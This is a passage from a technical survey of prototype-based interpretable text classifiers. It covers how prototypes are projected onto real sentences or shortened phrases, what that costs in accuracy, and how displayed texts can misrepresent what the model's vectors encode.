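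During training they find the three candidates most similar to each prototype *p* and average their embeddings to get a target, *c*. The prototype then moves towards *c* by an amount that depends on *d*, the distance between them, and on a threshold τ:

*p*′ = ω(*p* + τ*u*) + (1 − ω)*c*, where ω = sigmoid(γ(*d* − τ))

Here *u* is the direction from *p* to *c*, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When the prototype is far from the target, ω is close to 1 and the prototype takes a step of length τ. When the prototype is well within the threshold, ω is close to 0 and the prototype lands almost on *c*. The constant γ sets how sharply the rule switches between these two behaviors.

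Even a prototype that lands exactly on *c* is an average of three embeddings, and usually no single sentence has that embedding. If the three embeddings have length 1 and each pair has a cosine of 0.8, their average has a cosine of about 0.93 with each of them. A reader shown one of the sentences therefore sees only a close neighbour of the prototype. Wei and Zhu print all three, which suits an average better because the reader can look for what the sentences share.

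On five sets of reviews, the full model was between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points more accurate than a version without the alignment step. On IMDB film reviews, for example, accuracy was 90.3 per cent with alignment and 88.6 per cent without. Wei and Zhu think that the gradual updates make learning more stable. They did not test full projection onto a single sentence, so their results don't show whether a builder should prefer it to alignment.

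### Whole reviews or single sentences

The builder also chooses how much text each prototype represents. ProSeNet's prototypes stand for whole reviews, but Ming, Qu and colleagues used only reviews of fewer than 25 words, partly so that people could compare them easily. Friedrich and colleagues dropped texts of more than 40 tokens. Both studies' evidence for whole-text displays therefore comes from texts short enough to read quickly.

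Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, argue that showing a whole training text fails when texts are long. Their example is a ten-sentence review that complains about the wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money. A model that uses whole texts as prototypes would match it with other reviews that also cover several things, and the reader would have to guess what the match was based on.

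ProtoryNet splits a review into sentences and matches each one with its nearest prototype. A recurrent network then processes the sequence of matches and predicts the class. The reader sees the review's sentences in order, each beside a prototype sentence, and can follow how the mood changes. However, ProtoryNet has no class weight for each prototype, so the display cannot show the prediction as a simple sum. It also doesn't show how the recurrent network uses the sequence.

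Hong and colleagues compared a version of ProtoryNet with a fixed encoder against ProSeNet on six sets of reviews, separating reviews of fewer than 25 words from longer ones. ProtoryNet was more accurate on the longer reviews in five of the six sets, including Yelp, where it reached 94.9 per cent against ProSeNet's 93.1. On short Yelp reviews, ProSeNet was more accurate, at 94.3 per cent against 86.3. Short reviews made up less than a tenth of the Yelp, Amazon, IMDB and hotel data, so the sentence looks like the better unit for prototypes in ordinary reviews, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

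ProtoryNet's similarity scores need careful reading because they fall slowly with distance. Hong and colleagues compute them as exp(−d/10), where d is the plain distance, so a sentence at a distance of 1 from a prototype scores 0.90. ProSeNet would give it 0.37. A gap between a prototype's vector and its displayed sentence that would greatly lower the score in ProSeNet therefore barely lowers it in ProtoryNet.

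ProtoSurE is the surrogate in the earlier hotel review example, where a sentence about a spotless room matched a "Cleanliness" prototype. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) split each text at full stops, exclamation marks and question marks, score every sentence against every prototype, and add the scores. Because addition ignores order, a review that begins badly and ends well gets the same total as one with the same sentences in reverse. A sentence such as "But that was years ago" is also scored without the context of the sentence before it.

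ProtoSurE's prototypes start as the centres of clusters of sentence embeddings. Each centre is an average, so even before training it matches no sentence exactly. ProtoryNet starts instead from medoids, the most central member of each cluster, which are real sentences. Wei and colleagues then either freeze ProtoSurE's prototypes or train them further, and label each with its nearest sentence. They describe no projection. Further training made the surrogate agree more often with the language model it was imitating. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, agreement rose from 97.9 to 98.4 per cent on hotel reviews and from 81.8 to 83.2 per cent on consumer complaints.

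The sentence that ProtoSurE displays may lie some way from the prototype vector, a gap that projection could close. The surrogate may also disagree with the language model whose decisions it is supposed to explain, and projection would not fix that. Agreement between the two averages about 90 per cent but varies widely. With Qwen2.5 7B as the target, the surrogate gave the same answer for 98.6 per cent of hotel reviews, while with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B it did so for only 70.2 per cent of encyclopaedia entries.

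### The gap in trained models

Koulogeorge and colleagues found a gap between the vector and the displayed text for every prototype they measured in PROTOTEX and proto-lm, a similar model that three of the four researchers had helped build. They had trained each model on a five-class set of film reviews and on a set of cancer research texts.

Almost any model that skips projection will fail a check for exactly zero distance, because a freely trained vector of several hundred numbers will practically never coincide with the embedding of a text. The size of the gap therefore matters more than whether one exists. Koulogeorge and colleagues plot the distances but don't show how much error they cause in the scores or contributions that a reader sees. They also report a smaller gap in ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical notes. They suggest this is because its prototypes start as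 the average of each class's examples and its training objective does not directly push prototypes into clusters or apart.

The measurement refutes Das and colleagues' claim that PROTOTEX is faithful by design, because the sentences readers see are not the vectors the model uses.

A popular test of faithfulness does not check whether the text shown for a prototype matches what the prototype represents. The proto-lm paper used this test, removing prototypes from the final layer and measuring how much the prediction changed. Koulogeorge and colleagues point out that the experiment did not use the displayed texts, so it would have given the same result with any other texts in their place.

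In a related test on film reviews, Friedrich and colleagues removed the prototype that served as the top explanation for each prediction. Accuracy fell from 80.1 to 69.7 per cent in a model with projected prototypes and from 84.6 to 49.9 per cent in a word-level model without projection. Both drops show that the predictions depended on the prototype vectors. The result also applies to the displayed texts only in the projected model, because each vector there is the embedding of its text. The word-level model had the larger drop, but it is less certain that its displayed texts represent its vectors.

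### What projection costs

Projection moves prototypes away from the positions learned in training, so it can reduce accuracy. The cleanest measurements come from Friedrich and colleagues, who built models with ten prototypes on two encoders: SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to produce sentence embeddings, and the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The projected SBERT figures come from their main results, which match the projected CLIP figures exactly wherever the two can be compared.

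| Encoder and task | No prototypes | Prototypes, not projected | Prototypes, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp reviews | 94.9 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| SBERT, film reviews | 84.6 | 83.2 | 80.1 |
| SBERT, toxic comments | 84.4 | 83.1 | 73.2 |
| CLIP, Yelp reviews | 93.8 | 93.4 | 87.2 |
| CLIP, film reviews | 75.5 | 73.6 | 63.5 |
| CLIP, toxic comments | 80.8 | 80.7 | 67.8 |

Adding prototypes lowered the score by less than two points in every row. Projecting them onto real texts lowered it by up to 13, even though the procedure retrains the final layer afterwards. Nearly all of the loss in these models comes from the projection.

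Koulogeorge and colleagues report much smaller losses in accuracy, which they conclude are minor. They projected the prototypes of three models built on several encoders and tested them on up to five tasks. They report that average accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.94 for PROTOTEX. (The individual results they print average +0.74 for ProtoPatient and −3.12 for PROTOTEX.)

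Some losses were much larger than the averages. On RTE, where a model must decide whether one passage implies another, PROTOTEX lowered accuracy from 77.6 to 63.1 per cent with the BART encoder and from 66.7 to 53.0 per cent with BERT. Guessing gets about half the answers right. PROTOTEX's losses also varied greatly with the encoder, averaging about 5 points with BERT, RoBERTa and BART but only 0.6 with ELECTRA and Llama 2. More than half of proto-lm's total gain came from a single result, a rise from 84.3 to 94.0 per cent on the cancer texts.

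These figures also don't isolate the effect of projection, because Koulogeorge and colleagues adopted a new rule for selecting which prototypes to show at the same time, which included a ban on negative class weights. Choosing different prototypes to show cannot affect accuracy, but banning negative weights can. The effect could be large in PROTOTEX, which multiplies class weights by distances instead of similarities. Without negative weights, closeness to a prototype can no longer raise any class's total and can only hold down the totals of rival classes.

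The paper's appendix gives no results for projection alone. The closest to a separate test of it is ProtoPatient, which has no class weights for the ban to affect. Its results were mixed, with gains of 3.3 to 4.3 points on RTE and a loss of 4.1 points on the five-class film reviews with BART. The average change was small, but ProtoPatient has only one prototype per class, so this may not carry over to models with dozens.

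Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that PROTOTEX did worse because it does not assign its prototypes to classes, so a prototype that mostly supports one class may be matched to a text from another. In proto-lm, they matched each prototype only to texts from its own class. Their explanation is plausible, but the ban on negative weights could also account for some of the losses. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that made one change at a time.

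Koulogeorge and colleagues also projected 24 versions of proto-lm using different amounts of training data. Accuracy generally dropped sharply when many prototypes had to share a small pool of texts, but it rose noticeably with few prototypes and little data. They also tested models trained on short film reviews on longer film reviews and on tweets. The projected models did better than the originals on these texts, and the advantage grew with the number of prototypes.

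The two groups may disagree because their encoders were trained differently. Friedrich and colleagues trained only the prototypes and the final layer, so the encoder could not gather the training texts around the prototypes. Most of the models in the other study had encoders tuned to the task, which can bring texts and prototypes closer together during training, so that projection moves the prototypes less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. How much projection hurts performance probably varies enough that a builder would need to measure it on their own model.

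### When projection cannot change a prediction

Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when projection is harmless in their image model. The model's similarity score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where *d* is the distance from a prototype to the nearest patch of the input image and ε is a very small constant. The theorem applies to an image that the model classified correctly before projection.

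It assumes that every class has the same number of prototypes, *m*, and that each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. It also assumes that the image patch nearest to each prototype stays nearest after projection. The remaining assumptions limit how far the prototypes move, using a number δ between 0 and 1. A prototype of the correct class must start within √(1 − δ) of its nearest patch and may move by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its starting distance from that patch. A similar limit on movement applies to prototypes of the other classes.

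Under these conditions, projection can lower the correct class's total by at most

Δ = *m* × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and can raise any other class's total by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same if the correct class led by at least 2Δ.

The bound follows from the score's numerator and denominator. For a prototype of the correct class, the squared distance can grow by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so the change in the denominator lowers the score by at most log(1 + δ). The numerator was at most 2 − δ before the move and is at least 1 after it, which lowers the score by at most log(2 − δ). Adding these two limits and multiplying by the number of prototypes gives Δ.

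This guarantee is loose, and an image that fails its conditions may still keep its prediction. For δ = 0.5, prototypes of the correct class may move by up to 22 per cent of their distance from the image. With the ten prototypes per class that Chen and colleagues used, the theorem then requires a lead of 16.2. Choosing another δ hardly helps, because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) never falls below 2. The required lead is therefore always more than 13.8, even when the prototypes barely move. The assumption about class weights is also an idealisation, since Chen and colleagues start training with weights of −0.5 for the other classes and adjust the final layer later.

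For a text model that uses exp(−d²), a simpler condition follows from the limit on slope given earlier. If projection moves prototype *i* by a distance gᵢ, its similarity score for any input changes by at most 0.86 × gᵢ. The lead of class A over class B can then change by at most

0.86 × Σᵢ |weight of *i* for A − weight of *i* for B| × gᵢ

This bound approaches zero as the movements do, unlike the bound for images. If ten prototypes each move by 0.1 and each has class weights that differ by 2, the lead can change by at most 1.72. In the two-dimensional example, the prototype moves by 0.63 and has a weight of 2.1 for one class. If its weight for the other class is zero, the limit is 1.14. The actual change was 1.06. The condition covers only projection, so it no longer applies if the builder then retrains the final layer.

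A builder with held-out texts can also run them through the model before and after projection and count the predictions that change. Reading the texts whose predictions changed may be more useful than the count, because they show what the prototype captured before projection that no training text could replace.

### What a perfect match still hides

Projection guarantees that the displayed text corresponds to the prototype vector. But the score compares two whole texts, so the reader cannot tell from it which part of either text mattered.

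One prototype in Friedrich and colleagues' Yelp model is a review that complains about delivery, mean staff, small portions, poor food and high prices. If it scores 0.8 for similarity to an input that complains only about prices, the reader will naturally connect the two complaints about prices. But the model may have responded to the general anger of both reviews instead, and the reader can't tell which from the score. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, noting that prototype models still rely on an encoder nobody can interpret.

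Real reviews also contain many details unrelated to the class. One of the same model's prototypes calls a staff member named Jayden very helpful, and another calls one named Jose horrible. The name Jayden probably has no special role in the model, but the display shows it as prominently as the word "helpful". For the input "I really like the good food and kind service here", the prototype with the largest contribution was a review that begins "Oliver Rocks!" and praises a hidden gem at Mandalay Bay and great times with friends, but mentions neither food nor service. A reader could conclude that the model had made a mistake or was responding to the mention of a Las Vegas hotel, when the two texts may share only their enthusiasm.

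Showing one text also hides how varied the inputs near a prototype are. Ming, Qu and colleagues show a Negative prototype from their Yelp model that says the pizza is good but complains of extremely slow delivery. Someone who saw only this text would expect the prototype to respond to pizza, or at least to delays. Yet one of its neighbours, with a similarity of 0.76, reads "service was exceptional but food was so bland". Another likes the food but objects to a rule about mixing dishes. The three reviews seem to share a pattern of praise followed by "but" and a complaint, which a reader would have no reason to pick out from the pizza review alone.

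The problem grows with the number of inputs that one prototype covers. Hong and colleagues found that in a ProtoryNet model with 200 prototypes, trained on Amazon reviews, more than 40 per cent of sentences matched the same prototype. The one sentence shown to users for that prototype has to represent all of those sentences.

A builder can avoid some incidental detail by choosing the text by hand. It does not have to come from the training data, because the encoder can turn any sentence into a vector. Friedrich and colleagues replaced a rambling prototype about customer service and safety features with a user's own sentence, "They offer a bad service", and the model's accuracy went from 93.6 to 93.8 per cent. The new sentence is easier to read and names nobody. But it is also a new prototype, so users can no longer see from it what the original model had learned, only what the edited model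 uses.

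## Showing a phrase or shortened text

When a training review represents a prototype, a builder can delete words from it to remove incidental details. Alternatively, the model can use short phrases as prototypes from the start. Shortened reviews and phrases are quicker to read than a whole review, but words can change meaning when taken out of context.

### Deleting one word at a time

Ming and Qu extended ProSeNet's projection with a step they call simplification. Ordinary projection considers only whole training reviews. Simplification also considers their subsequences, meaning any selection of a review's tokens in their original order:

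*p*ᵢ ← the embedding of the subsequence nearest to *p*ᵢ

The encoder processes the shortened text alone, so the new vector depends only on the remaining words, which are exactly the words shown to the user.

Each token can either stay or go, so a review of T tokens has 2^T subsequences. The work of checking them all for N reviews grows as 2^T × N, written O(2^T N). For 64,000 reviews of 24 tokens, that means encoding about a trillion texts. Ming and Qu use beam search instead, which keeps only the best few candidates at each round:

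1. Find the three training reviews nearest to the prototype.
2. Make every version of these that lacks one more token, encode each version, and measure its distance from the prototype.
3. Keep the three nearest versions and return to step 2.
4. At the end, take the nearest text found in any round, whole or shortened, and set the prototype to its embedding.

The computation falls to O(wT²N), where w is the number of candidates kept, here three. The T² term arises because there are at most T rounds and each candidate has at most T tokens to delete. For 24 tokens, T² is 576, while 2^T is nearly 17 million.

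The lower figure is still too high, because only three reviews remain after the first step and the work in later rounds doesn't depend on N. Three 24-token reviews need at most 897 encodings per prototype, or about 90,000 for the 100 prototypes in the Yelp model. Encoding the training reviews once adds another 64,000.

The invented example below shows two rounds of the search. For brevity, it includes only one of the starting texts, "honestly the service was awful", which is at a distance of 0.60 from the prototype.

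| Token deleted | Text that remains | Distance from prototype |
|---|---|---|
| honestly | the service was awful | 0.45 |
| the | honestly service was awful | 0.55 |
| was | honestly the service awful | 0.58 |
| service | honestly the was awful | 0.90 |
| awful | honestly the service was | 1.40 |

The search keeps the first three rows. In the second round it deletes each of the four remaining tokens in turn from each row. That makes 12 deletions but only nine different texts, since deleting "honestly" and then "the" gives the same text as deleting them in the reverse order. The nearest three are "service was awful" at 0.38, "the service awful" at 0.42 and "honestly service awful" at 0.50. If the best text in the third round is "service awful" at 0.41, and nothing shorter comes closer than 0.38, the search returns "service was awful".

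Ming and Qu write that the search stops when no single deletion improves on the current candidates, but in their pseudocode it continues until no tokens are left and keeps the best text found. The second rule is safer because two deletions can help together when neither helps alone. In "food not bad, service awful", deleting only "not" or only "bad" may move the text away from a prototype about poor service, while deleting both moves it closer.

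They also say they prefer shorter prototypes, and the text below their formula defines a symbol for length. But the symbol doesn't appear in the formula, which measures only distance. It may have been left out by mistake. As printed, the objective doesn't reward brevity, so "service was awful" beats "service awful" by 0.03 even though "was" adds no information.

A builder who wants shorter texts can add a penalty for each token to the distance between the prototype and the text. With a penalty of 0.05, "service was awful" scores 0.38 + 0.15 = 0.53 and "service awful" scores 0.41 + 0.10 = 0.51. The prototype moves to the shorter text because its score is lower, even though it is slightly farther away. Without a penalty, simplification never moves a prototype farther than ordinary projection would, because the nearest whole review is always among the candidates.

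On Yelp, simplification cut the average length of the displayed texts from 20.1 to 15.1 tokens, with no significant difference in accuracy. On protein sequences, which are strings of amino acids, it cut the average from 274.5 to 130.7. Yelp readers still see, on average, three quarters of an already short review, which may be because the objective doesn't reward shortness.

The developer of *tf prosenet*, an independent reimplementation of the model, found the paper unclear about whether to simplify the text during training or only for display, and guessed that it was only for display. The formula and pseudocode support simplifying during training, since both assign the shortened text's embedding to the prototype. If a builder shortens the text only for display, the prototype keeps the embedding of the whole review, and readers again see text that differs from what the vector represents.

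### When deletion changes the meaning

In the best of Ming and Qu's published examples, simplification keeps the reviewer's opinion and cuts incidental details. It reduces a review that mentions a half-meat, half-cheese order and a sub to "really really good" and "definitely visit again". Other results are odder. One positive review keeps "excellent food", "nice" and "was amazing" but loses its only criticism, "a little pricey for the proportions". Another keeps "highly recommend", "the", "was" and "and" but loses "fabulous", "outstanding" and "delightful".

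In the complaint about slow service and greasy noodles, simplification deletes "wo n't" from "probably wo n't ever go back" but keeps "ever go back". The encoder may have learned that "ever go back" mostly occurs in complaints, in which case the negation would add little information. A person reading only the remaining words would take them for a recommendation or for nonsense.

Ming and Qu reduce this problem by printing the whole review with the kept words in capitals, so "wo n't" still appears in lower case. Participants in their user study also saw prototypes in this form, so their answers provide little evidence about how readers would cope with the shortened text alone.

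Two constructed examples show how far a shortened text can depart from its source.

| Training text | Words kept | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| the food was not bad at all | the food was bad | Mild praise becomes a complaint |
| the staff were lovely but the parking was awful | the staff were awful | A complaint about parking becomes one about the staff |

Beam search could produce either of these for a prototype that represents complaints. It compares each shortened text with the prototype but doesn't check whether the source supports that text. The full review in the second row is mixed, so it may be some way from the prototype, and deleting the praise brings it closer.

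After projection, "the staff were awful" matches the prototype vector exactly, but it misrepresents what the customer wrote. A caption such as "from a customer review" would therefore mislead.

A builder can reduce the risk by forbidding the search to delete words such as "not", "never" and "without", or by letting it delete only whole clauses. Both rules remove candidates, so the nearest remaining text may be farther from the prototype. Marking each gap with an ellipsis removes no candidates, and "the staff were … awful" at least shows the reader that something is missing. The builder can also classify the full and shortened texts and look at any pair that gets different classes. That check should catch the first row of the table if the model handles negation, but it may miss the second, since the model could reasonably classify both versions as negative, so a person has to read pairs like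 that one.

### Cutting off the end

Friedrich and colleagues let users shorten Proto-Trex's whole-sentence prototypes by deleting words from the end, which they call pruning. Because it deletes only from the end, pruning cannot put distant words next to each other. It removes words beyond roughly two sentences or 15 tokens, as long as the cosine similarity between the shortened text and the original stays above a threshold. The threshold is 0.8 by default, and users can change it.

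Pruning was applied to ten Yelp prototypes, and two were left whole because cutting them would have changed the sentiment too much. Accuracy stayed at 93.64 per cent. Several of the shortened prototypes break off mid-sentence. A complaint about a late table now ends "and didn't get our entree for" and has lost its last sentence, "The service was terrible", which stated the complaint most plainly.

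A threshold of 0.8 also permits a larger change in the model's scores than it seems to. Let *a* be the cosine between an input and the original text, and *b* the cosine between the original and the shortened text. The cosine between the input and the shortened text then lies somewhere between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For an input that scored 0.9 against the original, a threshold of 0.8 allows any score from 0.46 to 0.98 against the shortened text. Raising the threshold to 0.95 narrows the range to 0.72–0.99. The same formula applies to any displayed text in a model that uses cosine similarity, where *b* is the cosine between the prototype vector and the embedding of that text.

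In practice the scores may change much less. Friedrich and colleagues show the explanation for "I really like the good food and kind service here" before and after pruning. The similarity score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for one shortened prototype and fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for another, while the score for an unshortened prototype stayed at 0.84. These changes suggest that the model compares inputs with the shortened texts rather than using them only as labels.

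The explanation changed much more. The "Oliver Rocks!" review had contributed the most, at 4.20, but after pruning it was no longer among the top four, even though the fourth contributed only 0.52. Pruning had removed only the review's final words, "Great friends great times". The class weights of the other prototypes had also changed, one of them from 3.04 to 5.02, so retraining the final layer probably accounts for much of the difference. Unchanged accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the explanations stayed the same after the prototypes were shortened.

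### Prototypes made of a few words

When a prototype is shortened after training, the model still compares whole inputs with it. In Friedrich and colleagues' word-level version of Proto-Trex, the model compares small groups of words instead. The transformer produces a contextual embedding for every token in the input. The model then groups these embeddings into patches and finds the patch most similar to each prototype. The experiments used patches of four tokens.

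The number of patches depends on which tokens the model may combine. For a text of 12 words the choices are:

| Four words chosen from 12 | Number of patches |
|---|---|
| Adjacent words | 9 |
| Every second word | 6 |
| Any four words | 495 |
| Any four of eight words preselected by attention | 70 |

Allowing any four words soon becomes expensive. A text of 40 tokens has 91,390 such combinations but only 37 adjacent windows.

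Adjacent windows take little compute, but they can't link words that are far apart. In "the service at the rooftop bar last Friday was awful", no four-word window contains both "service" and "awful". Spaced windows can link more distant words, but the number of words they skip between tokens is fixed.

The attention method adds a layer that scores each word's importance. It keeps twice as many words as a prototype has, up to ten, and tries every combination of them. A four-word prototype therefore requires 70 combinations, however long the text is.

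On Yelp, adjacent windows were more accurate than attention with all three encoders. Windows scored 92.10 per cent against 89.66 with BERT, 95.32 against 94.16 with GPT-2, and 92.71 against 91.09 with DistilBERT. They also gave more readable phrases, because the attention layer tended to pick punctuation and stop words such as "the" and "of".

Friedrich and colleagues cite earlier research that found the embeddings of punctuation and stop words to be among those that vary most with context. A comma's embedding can therefore contain much information about the sentence around it. Picking the comma may have helped the classification, but a reader who is shown a comma as the reason for a prediction learns nothing from it.

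### Context hidden in a phrase

The same problem affects phrases that look sensible. For example, a display might show only "the food was great" from the invented review "the food was great until the new owners arrived". The encoder processed the whole review before producing the embeddings of those four words, so those embeddings may include information about the decline that followed. If the prototype counts towards Negative, the reader sees praise as a reason for a negative prediction and cannot find out why.

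The encoder determines which words can affect a phrase's embedding. BERT uses words on both sides of a token, so "until" can affect its embedding of "great". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so each embedding reflects only the words up to that point, and a display needs to add only the earlier text to show everything that could have influenced the phrase's embedding. Other next-token models also use only earlier text, and Ley and colleagues display training fragments that stop where the prediction begins, such as "which cultivates in each student a sense of".

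Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings in an adjacent window already contain information from the rest of the text, and that this information "cannot be visualized easily". This strong dependence on context is also why they found projection unsuitable at word level and treat the nearest phrase only as an approximate label. They report accuracy after projection only for the sentence-level models, so how much accuracy is lost at word level is unknown.

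A likely reason for the loss is that the same four words have a different embedding in every review. Any embedding the builder could project a prototype onto includes details of one particular review. A learned prototype that responds to hundreds of reviews may be far from all of these embeddings.

Even if projection were harmless, readers would need the source text as well as the phrase to see what the vector represents. The vector would match "the food was great" as it occurs in one review, which also mentions new owners and a decline, and might not match the same words in an entirely positive review. Friedrich and colleagues sensibly highlight the four words within the full review instead of printing them alone.

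ProSeNet's simplification has no hidden context of this kind because it cuts the text before encoding it, whereas word-level Proto-Trex encodes the text before picking out the phrase. Both methods could display the same phrase, and the reader could not tell which one produced it. But cutting first makes the encoder process fragments unlike anything in its training data. For example, the embedding of "the was and was highly recommend" can be reproduced exactly but is hard to interpret.

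A builder can test how much a phrase's embedding depends on the surrounding text by putting the phrase into several other texts and measuring its similarity to the prototype in each. Suppose "the food was great" has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the prototype in its original review. If the similarity stays near 0.90 in a dozen other reviews, the phrase can fairly be shown alone. If it ranges from 0.40 to 0.90, the surrounding words matter and should be shown too. Encoding the phrase alone is quicker, but a low similarity may only mean that the encoder handles isolated phrases badly, as some do.

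A convolutional network can avoid hidden context. It computes one vector for each run of, say, four adjacent words. A prototype in the same space then represents a four-word phrase, and the display shows the training phrase with the nearest vector. If the network has a single convolutional layer and takes fixed word vectors as input, which are the same in every text, a phrase has the same vector wherever it occurs. A builder can therefore project a prototype onto the phrase without including information from the rest of the source review. Prototype networks of this type can classify sentiment about as accurately as convolutional networks without prototypes.

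The drawback is that a window's vector cannot reflect words outside the window. In "nobody could say that the food was great", one window contains "the food was great" and has the same vector it would have in a positive review. Another window may contain "nobody could say that", but no four-word window includes both the denial and the praise of the food. Adding more convolutional layers, or starting from a transformer's contextual embeddings, would help the model with such sentences, but the vectors would then depend again on words the user is not shown.

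### Phrases taken from the input

The methods so far shorten what the reader sees of the prototype. ProtoLens picks a phrase from the *input* and still represents the prototype by whole training sentences. Wei and Zhu designed it for reviews that mix praise and criticism. For each prototype, the model finds a relevant span of the input in four steps:

1. It divides the input into n-grams, encodes each one separately, and calculates its cosine similarity with the prototype.
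2. A small neural network takes this row of similarities and produces several bell curves, each with a centre, a width and a weight.
3. The model picks the curve with the largest weight and cuts out the text from one width before the centre to one width after it.
4. It encodes that span alone and calculates its cosine similarity with the prototype. After rescaling, this becomes the prototype's similarity score.

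The bell curves form a mixture model, which normally describes data as a blend of overlapping groups. Here, each curve marks a possible region of the text. To place the centre of a curve, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the number of n-grams. In an input of 20 n-grams, an output of 0.6 puts the centre at 12, and a width of 1 gives a span from 11 to 13. The network sets the width separately for each input and prototype, so spans can vary in length, unlike Proto-Trex's four-word patches.

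The weights come from stick-breaking, in which the first curve takes a fraction of a stick of length 1, the second takes a fraction of what is left, and so on. With fractions of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.3, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07. The model uses the second curve because its weight is the largest. Stick-breaking lets the model give almost no weight to curves it doesn't need.

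A trained network places the centre of the chosen span, so the span may not include the n-gram most similar to the prototype. A builder should count how often it does. Wei and Zhu tested ProtoLens without its alignment step and without the training term that keeps prototypes apart, but not without span extraction, so their accuracy figures don't show how much the spans help. They also varied the n-gram length from one word to nine. Five words worked best on all three sets of reviews they tried, and they suggest that shorter n-grams lack context while longer ones add noise.

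Wei and Zhu's examples from film reviews are mostly easy to follow. The span "some great actors playing these characters" scores 0.730 with a prototype about good acting, and "there was no character development" scores 0.664 with a negative one. A third span, "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours", scores 0.676 with a prototype they describe as frustration with the film. Out of context, the phrase could just as well come from someone who enjoyed the film.

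ProtoLens computes the score from the span alone, so the reader sees the same text that the score is based on. A puzzling match of this kind therefore suggests a possible weakness in the model rather than context missing from the display. However, the choice of span depends on the similarities of every n-gram in the review, and the display doesn't show why the model chose this span over the others.

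*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) splits each sentence at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons. It then encodes the pieces, called subsentences, and matches each one to its most similar prototype. For example, "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" becomes two pieces that each make sense alone. Readers are therefore unlikely to see a fragment like "breathtaking, but the staff", which a fixed window could easily produce.

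The prototypes in ProtoSiTex also represent subsentences, but the reader sees a written summary for each one instead of a training phrase. Nareti and colleagues collect the training subsentences nearest to a prototype and have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarise what they share. Their published examples pair a phrase from the input with a summary such as "Housekeeping: excellence in service marred by pest issues".

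Punctuation does not reliably mark where one topic ends and the next begins. Nareti and colleagues' model misclassified the hotel review "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the fall", giving it a label for the room but not for the location. They attribute the error to overlap between the prototypes. The splitting rule may also have contributed, because the review has no comma, so the whole text is one piece and matches only one prototype.

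Splitting at commas can also separate words that belong together. The made-up sentence "this is not, as the website claims, a quiet hotel" splits into "this is not", "as the website claims" and "a quiet hotel". The last piece would probably match a prototype for praise, and the display would show the reader "a quiet hotel" even though the guest denied that the hotel was quiet.

For hotel reviews, a builder can compare the chosen phrases with human judgements. Nareti and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark the words responsible for each label in 3,002 reviews. Close agreement with these marks would show that the phrases are plausible. To test whether the model relied on a phrase, the builder needs another method, such as removing it from the input and measuring how much the prediction changes.

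## Marking the words that matter

Instead of shortening a prototype, a display can keep the whole text and mark the important words, so that readers still see a "not" or a "but" even if it is unmarked. A keyword mask labels each token as important or not, and the important ones can be shown in bold or colour. Graded highlighting gives each token a score and shows higher scores in darker shades. Converting the scores into a mask requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can determine whether two words or ten are marked in the same sentence.

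Marks on the input show which of the user's words brought it close to a prototype, while marks on the prototype's displayed text show which words of a training example account for the resemblance. Marks on the input are easier to test because deleting words from the input can change the prediction, and deleting them from the displayed text cannot.

### Finding the words by deletion

In "This Reads Like That", Fanconi and colleagues find the important words by deleting tokens and measuring how far the similarity falls. They mark the input in four steps:

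1. Delete each token in turn, encode the remaining text, and compute its similarity to the prototypes that contributed most to the prediction.
2. Keep the deletion that lowers the similarity most.
3. Repeat until ten tokens are gone. The total drop is the "full distance".
4. Mark the fewest deleted tokens that together account for at least 75 per cent of the full distance.

To mark the prototype's text, they delete words from the training sentence instead and measure its similarity to the input.

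Suppose the input is "the waiter was rude and the soup arrived cold after an hour", and ten deletions lower its similarity from 0.80 to 0.30. The full drop is 0.50, so the marked words must account for at least 75% of that, or 0.375.

| Deleted | Similarity afterwards | Drop | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| cold | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| hour | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
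| seven more words | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Three words pass the threshold and two don't, so the reader sees "the waiter was **rude** and the soup arrived **cold** after an **hour**". The number of marked words varies with the text, and they can be any distance apart, unlike the words in Proto-Trex's four-word windows.

The three words account for 78 per cent of the full distance but only about half of the original score of 0.80. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge assuming that ten deletions can erase the similarity between any two sentences. This is reasonable for one-sentence film reviews but not for long texts. If ten deletions lower the similarity of a 200-word review from 0.80 to 0.72, the full distance is only 0.08, and words that account for 0.06 are enough to pass the threshold. The marked words would seem to explain the similarity as well as they do in the waiter example, although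 most of it remains after all ten deletions. A builder can show this by printing the remaining similarity.

The search is also slow. Ten rounds on a text of T tokens require 10T − 45 encodings, which is 205 for 25 tokens and 1,955 for 200. Marking a 25-token input and three prototype texts of the same length takes 820 encodings, compared with one for the prediction. Fanconi and colleagues list this amount of computation as a limitation. A builder can avoid some of these encodings by storing the embeddings of the shortened prototype texts, which do not depend on the input.

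### Why the same prototype gets different marks

Fanconi and colleagues show one negative prototype, which begins "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted", next to two inputs. One input calls a film insufferable and likely to put viewers to sleep, while the other complains about a clumsy last scene. The important words in the prototype can change with the input, because the prototype can be similar to each input for different reasons.

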